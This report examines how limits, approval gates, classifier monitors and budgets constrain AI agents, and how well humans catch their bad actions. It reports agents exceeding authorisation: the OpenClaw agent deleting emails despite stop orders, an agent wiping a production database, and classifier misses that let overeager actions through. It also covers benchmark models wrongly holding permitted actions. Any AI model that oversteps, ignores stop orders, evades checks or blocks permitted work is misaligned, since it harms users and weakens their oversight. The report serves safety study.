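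In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer for phase 1 but doesn't address the later phases, which worry other critics more. The American College of Physicians objects to AI approving any request without a physician reviewing it at the time, because a routine request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" once it covers only an initial group of cases.

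The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that covering clinicians often work through queues of renewal requests with limited review of each patient. Pharmacists in Utah may also give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office concedes that a local pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

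The memo also shows that the original list treated very different medicines alike. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the office has since removed it. For three drugs that reduce clotting, the memo proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill. Any worrying answer would go to a physician, and patients would see a physician after about 90 days. Ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the signed list, was not among the three. The office also said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

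Utah has extended the approach to new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then do daily reviews of prescriptions already issued to 500 patients, and finally check a weekly sample. Nolla needs fewer advance checks than Doctronic, even though starting a treatment takes more clinical judgement than renewing one. The narrower list partly justifies this, because the app can choose only among preapproved treatments for one condition, and a mistake with an acne cream is usually less dangerous than one with a blood thinner.

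A state can waive only its own requirements, not federal ones, notes Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology. She asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. That lets the pilot continue but doesn't settle whether the app needs federal approval.

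### Are lists of domains good policy?

Lists are predictable and easy to audit. Doctronic can check whether a medicine is on Utah's list before the system renews it, and an auditor can later compare the list with the pharmacy's records. A term like "high-stakes decision" is much harder to apply, because two careful people can disagree about whether refusing a refund counts. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published list. Utah's list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, although under the agreement, the listed medicines were supposed to have low abuse potential. The state later removed the medicine.

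Lists also cover harmless tasks. Vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban were on Utah's list, and a physician had to approve either one for the first 250 patients. The exceptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act reduce this problem but make the law less predictable, because someone has to judge whether a task is narrow or merely preparatory.

Harm outside the Annex III list is a bigger problem for agents. The list doesn't cover what the agent in Malhotra's example was doing when it deleted about 200 computing jobs, or a retailer's agent that deletes the wrong account. It also omits algorithmic trading, although separate EU rules require throttles for that. The Commission can add uses within Annex III's existing areas, but only after someone has recognised the danger. Adding every domain where an agent might delete something important would make the list too broad to be useful.

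A list of high-risk uses works better as a minimum than as a complete policy. It suits uses where a wrong decision can seriously affect someone who had no say in how the agent was set up, such as a job applicant or a borrower. Organisations still need rules for particular actions, both within those uses and outside them.

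## Do reviewers catch the bad actions that limits send to them?

A risk tier, law or usage policy can send an action to a person for review, but this prevents harm only if the person rejects the bad ones. In experiments from 2026, people who had to approve an agent's actions or hand over its work missed about a quarter to two-thirds of the problems, depending on what they saw and how the system prompted them. Some companies now let a second AI model do most of the reviewing, but that model also makes errors.

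### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from having to approve requests too often. Automation bias, the tendency to trust the agent too much, can affect even the first request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds a slower effect, which Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less skill and awareness its operators keep, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it won't help a reviewer who trusts the agent too much or no longer knows the work.

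Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts. That rate could come from careful or careless review. If 7% of the proposed actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 93%, but so would someone who refused 7% of requests at random without reading them. Telling the two apart requires knowing what share of the bad actions people approve.

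Users' own accounts suggest that some review requests carefully and others don't. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7% believe they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. These reports leave out every case in which a user read the prompt and refused, so they can't show how often review works.

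### How often people approve bad actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people in the US who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on the actions one at a time approved 40% of those seven.

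The approval rate varied a lot between actions. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call even though they hadn't asked for it. The approval rate for the six actions other than the phone call was 32%.

Fatigue probably explains little of this, because the 18 decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total. In a second group, a model decided on eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People approved those seven 46% of the time, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful.

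A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules sent them an overreaching action to review, they approved it 67% of the time. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but the experiment can't show that. Yan also recruited some of this group later and didn't assign them randomly.

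The information on the screen seems to matter more than the number of prompts. The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, compared four screens. Twenty people used each screen, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
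| The exact details of the tool call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, which also roughly doubled the time they took to judge. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

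Real reviewers see far fewer bad requests. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, reviewers with the short description would accept 91% of all requests. That is close to the 93% for Claude Code, but it would include more than half of the unsafe requests. Out of every thousand requests, ten would be unsafe. Reviewers with the best screen would stop about eight of those, but they would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. The rates might well get worse in practice, because people who rarely see a bad request have little reason to expect one.

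### Reviewing finished work

Some reviewers check an agent's finished work instead of approving its actions one at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

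Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would have revealed little. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

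In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. When the next task had a hidden defect, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it once out of 11 times. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results suggest that the warning effect of a visible failure can fade quickly.

Long records of an agent's steps are hard to review too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors in such records. A new interface for navigating the records made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well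 they corrected them. This is an argument for preventing bad actions rather than relying on people to catch them. People who aren't looking for trouble notice even less. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that someone had compromised their agent.

### Does review get worse over time?

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how people's reviewing changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews.

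Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. But the agents received updates during those months and may have written better code, which would justify more approvals. The study has no measure of code quality that could show whether they did.

The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The findings are a good reason to test long-serving reviewers, but they don't prove that these reviewers missed more defects.

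### Watching and interrupting instead of approving

Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied whole sessions of Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

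Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

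The rise to 9% doesn't show that experienced users catch more bad actions, because there are other possible explanations. The data on automatic approval covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

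In the sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which Anthropic considers an upper bound because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes hundreds of small edits is counted hundreds of times, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

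Anthropic concludes from these results that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Yan's results partly support this, since people who approved or rejected every action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones.

Once an agent has taken an irreversible action, it is too late for a supervisor to intervene. A supervisor can stop the agent's next email but not the one it has just sent. The problem is worse when the agent acts quickly. The agent in Malhotra's example deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds. At that rate, an engineer who took 30 seconds to notice and stop it would still have lost about 67.

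As a compromise, people could approve only the irreversible actions and watch the rest. At the 0.8% rate, they would get about eight requests per thousand tool calls. This would suit a coding agent better than the retailer's support agent, which sends a message to a customer in nearly every conversation. Anthropic notes that software development is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the output before they release it. The compromise also requires software that recognises irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

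### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a second model, the classifier. Each action passes through these steps:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed in a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
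3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage examines the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

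The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This keeps a persuasive but wrong justification from influencing the decision, but it also means that the classifier can't always check a claim. If the agent cancels a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

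Anthropic tested the system on ordinary tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised, and simulated data leaks.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions let through (of 52) | Simulated leaks let through (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks in 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

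Nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate, and halving its width would take about four times as many cases. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

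The figures apply to a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model could do better or worse. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) describes an outside test of auto mode called AmPermBench, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts covering 253 actions that changed something. The test's main finding was that auto mode let unsafe actions through, although it also blocked safe ones.

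The 17% miss rate is lower than those of the people in the experiments, but the actions were too different for a fair comparison. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

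### How Cursor's Auto-review compares

Cursor's coding tool has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that most actions never reach the tool's classifier, because allowlists or a sealed environment already cover them. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, as in auto mode. The tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

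Cursor's 4% isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, because it includes actions that the classifier was right to block, while the 0.4% counts only ordinary actions. Gomes and McPeak tested Auto-review on 6,122 labelled examples from Cursor's own sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't report what share of bad actions it missed. Their figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but not how often it stops the actions it should.

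The two classifiers also have access to different information. Cursor's can open files in the project, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Anthropic doesn't give its classifier the contents of files the agent has read, because someone could have planted instructions in them.

### Do models know when to ask a person?

*SteerBench-Work* tests how well models decide whether an agent should proceed with an action or hold it for review. Serdar and Mertayak wrote 106 workplace scenarios, many modelled on public incidents, and ran 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on each. The right answer was to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50.

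The models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed, and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those they should have held. They did best on scenarios based on famous failures, where they were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for companion scenarios that reverse the right decision. In one scenario based on a real scandal, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a calculation that a legal check has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In the companion scenario, the agent is about to send a single debt notice with signed confirmation that it is lawful and correct, and 24 of the 30 still held it.

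The exact rates depend on who decides the right answers. Three human raters agreed with the benchmark's labels in 87.7% of cases, and when the raters' majority view was used instead, the models wrongly held 41.1% of permitted actions. The scenarios are also short written descriptions that already lay out the evidence, and the permitted actions may be harder to judge than the forbidden ones.

Auto mode erred in the opposite direction, missing 17% of overeager actions while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary ones. The two results are compatible because ordinary coding actions are mostly easy to allow, while *SteerBench-Work* concentrates on permitted actions that look alarming. For the retailer, a model that holds too many actions is safer at first, but it fills the employees' queue with requests they should approve. A larger model won't necessarily help, since some small models did better than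 larger ones on the benchmark. More reasoning improved some models but made others worse.

### How many requests can reviewers handle?

The daily workload of a review team is

hours needed = requests × minutes per request / 60.

If the retailer's agent sends 300 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, the team needs 15 hours a day. Two employees who each review for six hours provide only 12, so they would leave 60 requests unanswered every day. The backlog would reach 300 after five days.

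Having just enough hours isn't sufficient either, because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard model of queues, with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait is

*m* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *m* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. With three-minute reviews, the average wait is 3 minutes at 50% use, 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. A team that wants quick answers has to leave its reviewers some slack.

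Overloading reviewers may also make review less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. The result follows from the assumed fatigue rather than from observing real reviewers, but it shows how additional review can let more dangerous actions through if harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention.

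More agents make the problem worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists overloaded oversight as one of the failures to expect when agents interact, with the overload building faster than people can intervene. If the retailer's team can't keep up, it can add reviewers or change the tiers so that fewer actions need approval. Rushing each review would be a mistake, because Dissanayake's participants spent much longer on the tasks where they found the defect than on those where they missed it.

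### How to check the reviewers

Teams often track the override rate, the share of requests that reviewers refuse or change. Like the 93% acceptance rate, it is hard to interpret alone. A rate near zero could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading the requests.

Planted test errors help to distinguish the two. The retailer could add refund requests it knows are wrong to the queue, and have the software block them even if an employee approves them. The planted requests should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since an absurdly large refund would be too easy to spot. The retailer also needs to plant many of them, because if a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

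Test results also make the override rate more informative. Let *R* be the share of real requests that reviewers refuse, *q* the share of bad requests they refuse, and *f* the share of good requests they wrongly refuse. The retailer can estimate *q* from planted errors and *f* from planted requests that it knows to be correct. The share of real requests that are bad is then

*b* = (*R* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*).

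If reviewers refuse 7% of requests, catch 80% of planted errors and wrongly refuse 5% of correct requests, about 2.7% of requests are bad. Reviewers miss a fifth of those, so they approve about five bad actions in every thousand requests. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the rate of wrong refusals, so the test needs many correct requests as well as planted errors.

Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend extra checks on reviewers who approve many requests in a row. Such a streak is weak evidence of careless reviewing, since a careful reviewer who rightly refuses 2% of requests still has a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row. Yu, Jia and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate changes over time, next to data on defects found later. Such feedback may help. In Dissanayake's experiment, people caught 28% of hidden defects before they saw the results of their first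 three tasks and 51% afterward, although practice could also explain the improvement.

They also suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agent's work. This could limit habituation, but it does harm if the replacements know less about the subject. A retailer can rotate refund reviews among trained support staff more easily than a hospital can rotate dose changes among doctors from different specialties.

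### What should happen when nobody answers

An unanswered request should not count as approval if the action is hard to undo. Claude Code follows a strict version of this rule when it runs without a user interface. It ends the run if the classifier's refusals reach the limit and there is nobody to ask.

If no employee answers a refund request within an hour, the retailer's system could pass it to a second employee while the agent tells the customer that someone is checking it. The agent should also ask for approval before it starts a series of actions that it can't safely leave half done, such as cancelling an order and then refunding it.

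Sometimes waiting does more harm than acting. The retailer could authorise the agent in advance to lock a customer's account if a thief seems to be using it, since an employee can easily unlock it later. The agent would still have to wait for an answer before deleting the account.

An approval that arrives late may no longer fit the situation. For example, the customer may have returned half the order in the meantime, making the full refund under review too large. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, an approval covers only the exact action the reviewer saw, and the system checks again if any detail of that action changes.

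## When does each kind of limit fail, and how can they be combined?

An action-count limit fails when one action does all the damage, and review by risk fails when the damage comes from many actions that are each too minor to review. Both happened in early 2026, when one agent destroyed a company's database and another deleted hundreds of its user's emails.

### One deletion, and hundreds of them

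PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to its cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. This account comes from the founder, who also blames the cloud provider, Railway, whose system erased the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

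OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. No useful cap on actions would have prevented the deletion, because even a cap of one deletion would have allowed it. A topic restriction probably wouldn't have helped either, since the agent was presumably still working on a permitted subject. An approval gate on production deletions would have given someone the chance to refuse, but a reviewer who believed the backups were safe might have approved the call. It would have been safer to give the agent no credentials that could delete production data.

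In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk and kept going while she sent it orders to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

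The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was larger, and in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she suggests that its size triggered context compaction, in which the software shortens a long history so that the model can still process it. The shortened version may have left out her instruction to ask first. The weeks of testing were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on her real inbox, because the test inbox didn't put it under the same load.

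A cap of 20 deletions an hour, enforced by the email system, would have limited the loss to about 20 emails, regardless of what the model had forgotten. A software approval gate would have stopped the first deletion. Yue had tried to create such a gate, but only in the prompt. However, a gate on every deletion would make an agent nearly useless for clearing out an inbox. Because one deleted email rarely matters much, a tier scheme could reasonably have let the agent delete a single email without approval. The same rule would have let it delete the next few hundred.

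A cap also has to count the right unit. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is nearly 480 files a second, far more than a model could request one at a time, so some commands must have each deleted many files. As with the computing jobs in Malhotra's example, a cap would have had to count deletions rather than tool calls.

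| Failure | Action-count limit | Topic restriction | Review by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe action, as at PocketOS | No help | No help if the task is on topic | Stops it if the reviewer understands the effect |
| Many minor actions, as in Yue's inbox | Stops them at the cap | No help | No help if each action is in a low tier |
| One command with thousands of effects | Works only if it counts the effects | No help | Works if the tier depends on the command's details |
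| A dangerous answer on a barred subject | No help | Stops it if the software recognises the subject | No help if messages are in a low tier |
| Permitted actions that together leak data | No help | No help | Works only if software tracks earlier steps |

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives an example of the last row, a database read followed by an external message.

### An ordinary day at the retailer

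Suppose the retailer's agent takes 1,252 actions a day, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Action | Number per day | Loss if wrong | Expected loss per day | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Message | 200 | $5 | $10 | $0.05 |
| Refund | 50 | $100 | $50 | $1 |
| Account deletion | 2 | $2,000 | $40 | $20 |
| Total | 1,252 | | $100 | |

If the agent stops for review at every 20th action, employees do 62 reviews a day. They check about a twentieth of each kind of action, which covers about $5 of the expected loss. Most of these reviews are of look-ups, and employees review an account deletion only once every ten days on average. If they instead review every refund and deletion, they do 52 reviews a day and cover $90 of the expected loss, about 18 times as much.

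The comparison assumes that reviewers are perfect and that they see only the action at the stop. In the experiments described earlier, people missed a quarter to two-thirds of the problems. At those rates, reviewing refunds and deletions would cover $30 to $67.50, still far more than $5. The second assumption matters more. If reviewers also read the 19 actions before each stop, they could find nearly every error, but they would have to read nearly all 1,252 actions, and most of the errors would already have taken effect.

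At $2 per check, the figure used earlier to set the retailer's refund limit, both schemes cost more than they save. The 62 stops would cost $124 to prevent $5 of losses, and the 52 reviews would cost $104 to prevent $90. Reviewing only the two deletions would cost $4 and prevent $40. With a 1% error rate and a perfect reviewer, checking a refund is worthwhile only above $200, so the retailer should review only refunds above that amount.

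### A day with a fault

The calculation, like the formula for compounding errors, assumes that errors are independent, and a software fault breaks that assumption. Suppose a fault makes the agent send 5,000 wrong messages in a day. Messages don't need approval, so the tier rule allows all of them and the retailer loses $25,000. A cap of 300 messages a day would limit the loss to $1,500. If the fault began after the day's 200 ordinary messages, only 100 wrong ones would go out, and the retailer would lose $500.

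The cap is 50% above the normal volume, so it would rarely interrupt an ordinary day. It saves at least $23,500 when the fault occurs. If that happened once a year, the cap would be worth about $64 a day, not far below the $90 covered by reviewing refunds and deletions. However, the cap would delay legitimate messages on unusually busy days. If a product recall led to 600 of them, half would wait until an employee had looked at a few and raised the cap.

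Stopping at every 20th action would work much better here than on an ordinary day. Once the fault began, a perfect reviewer would see a wrong message within 20 actions, then several more in a row. If the reviewer stopped the agent after three, at most about 60 wrong messages would have gone out, a loss of $300. Regular sampling is therefore good for catching systematic errors but poor for catching isolated ones. However, someone has to read 62 actions every normal day, whereas with the cap nobody has to review actions until it triggers.

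### A ceiling on each action and a ceiling on the total

A ceiling on each action limits the damage from one mistake, while a cumulative ceiling limits the total effect of many. For example, if a retailer capped refunds at $250 per customer per month, the cap would stop a dishonest customer's third refund of $120. It would not stop a fault that sent wrong refunds to hundreds of different customers, so the retailer also needs a ceiling on total refunds per day. If it normally pays out $5,000 a day, it could set that ceiling at $7,500.

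*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens without a cumulative ceiling. In Chen's design, an agent has a budget, and the software sets part of it aside as a reserve before each risky action. The software blocked a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675 units and the budget was only 500. Ten $50 coupons cost the retailer the same amount, but all ten went through because each fell within the limit for small payments and needed no reserve.

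Chen fixed this by adding up what the agent gives each customer over a rolling period. For a total of *E* dollars, the reserve is

1.5 × (*E* − 50) if *E* is above 50, and zero otherwise.

The ten coupons then need the same 675 units as the refund. But if the software counted them against the budget one at a time, seven would still get through, because seven need 450 units and eight need 525. Chen's final version therefore calculates the reserve for the whole bundle before the agent pays any of it. This works only if the software has all ten requests in advance. A customer who asked for one coupon a day could still collect seven, for a loss of $350 instead of $500.

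### Shared budgets and separate caps

In a weighted budget, riskier actions use up more of a shared allowance. The retailer could assign points in proportion to the possible loss, with 1 point for a message, 20 for a refund and 400 for a deletion. An ordinary day would use 2,000 points, and the retailer might allow 3,000. Alternatively, it could cap each kind of action separately, also at 50% above the number on an ordinary day. The table shows the largest loss if a fault uses up the whole allowance.

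| Where the fault is | Shared budget of 3,000 points | Caps of 300 messages, 75 refunds and 3 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Refunds only | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Deletions only | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| All three | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The two schemes allow the same total loss, but separate caps protect much better against a fault in one kind of action. With a shared budget, a fault in messages would also use up the points needed for honest customers' refunds. The shared budget is more flexible, however. On a day with 200 messages, 100 refunds and no deletions, the agent would use 2,200 points and could finish its work, while the separate cap on refunds would hold back 25 of them. The retailer could combine the two schemes by using a shared budget for the overall risk and a tight cap on messages.

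### How the Authority Frontier sets prices

Chen's framework, the Authority Frontier, has a more elaborate way of counting actions against a budget. Software first sorts each action into one of seven classes: reading, adding data, modifying data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. Reading, adding data and small payments normally need no reserve from the budget. For any other action, the reserve is the software's estimate of how much worse the result could be than that of a safe substitute, plus a margin for error. If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets only the substitute, such as a trial run of the change or a draft payment for a person to approve. The frontier is the curve showing how much the agent may do at each budget, with riskier actions counting for more.

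In a simulation of five customer-service cases, Chen compared budgets with a static cap on the size of each action. The simulation also counted wrongly refusing a customer as a loss, since otherwise blocking everything would look best.

| Control | Weighted share of actions allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Static cap | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
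| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The budget of 700 allowed about as much as the static cap and lost half as much. The test used only five invented cases, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it would work for a real retailer. It also doesn't show that a weighted budget beats a simple count, because the cap limited the size of an action rather than the number of actions.

Chen's database tests show a more serious problem with budgets. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs, including some in which the agent had tried to destroy data. With a budget of up to 6,250 units, no destructive action went through. At 6,500, the budget was large enough to allow one, and 53% of the runs included it. The average loss rose to $947, close to the roughly $1,075 lost with no control. In live tests at the same budget, two GPT models carried out the destructive action in all five of their runs,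 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

A budget does not prevent a catastrophe that fits within it, so an action like the one at PocketOS needs its own gate, however much of the budget is left.

The software must also classify an action correctly to assign it the right number of units. In another of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a database table through a general-purpose tool. The software treated the command as an ordinary outside request and assigned it 230 units instead of 1,000, so it ran within a budget of 500. Chen's stricter version reads the command itself before assigning units.

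### How RATION learns limits from past runs

A team that has no loss estimates can base its limits on what agents normally do. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Perplexity and two American universities that takes this approach. A language model first reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. The system then adds limits based on past runs of similar tasks. It allows only the tools that those runs used, and it sets thresholds for three totals: all tool calls, calls that change something or contact outsiders, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs. For example, if 95 out of 100 scheduling tasks took 12 calls or fewer, the threshold would be 12.

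RATION blocks any action that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool outside the list. When the agent is about to exceed a threshold, the software instead holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. This suits a legitimate task that is longer than usual, but it wouldn't contain a persistent fault. If the retailer's cap of 300 messages worked this way, the agent could send all 5,000 after seven such prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that a deployment could require the user's confirmation instead, which would be better for messages.

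They tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% |

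Some of the 13 rival defences stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but they left the agent able to complete far fewer tasks. A filter that restricts the agent's tools cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

None of the rivals was a plain cap on the number of actions. The closest evidence comes from a test that switched on RATION's controls one after another:

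| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions from the request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus total limits from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
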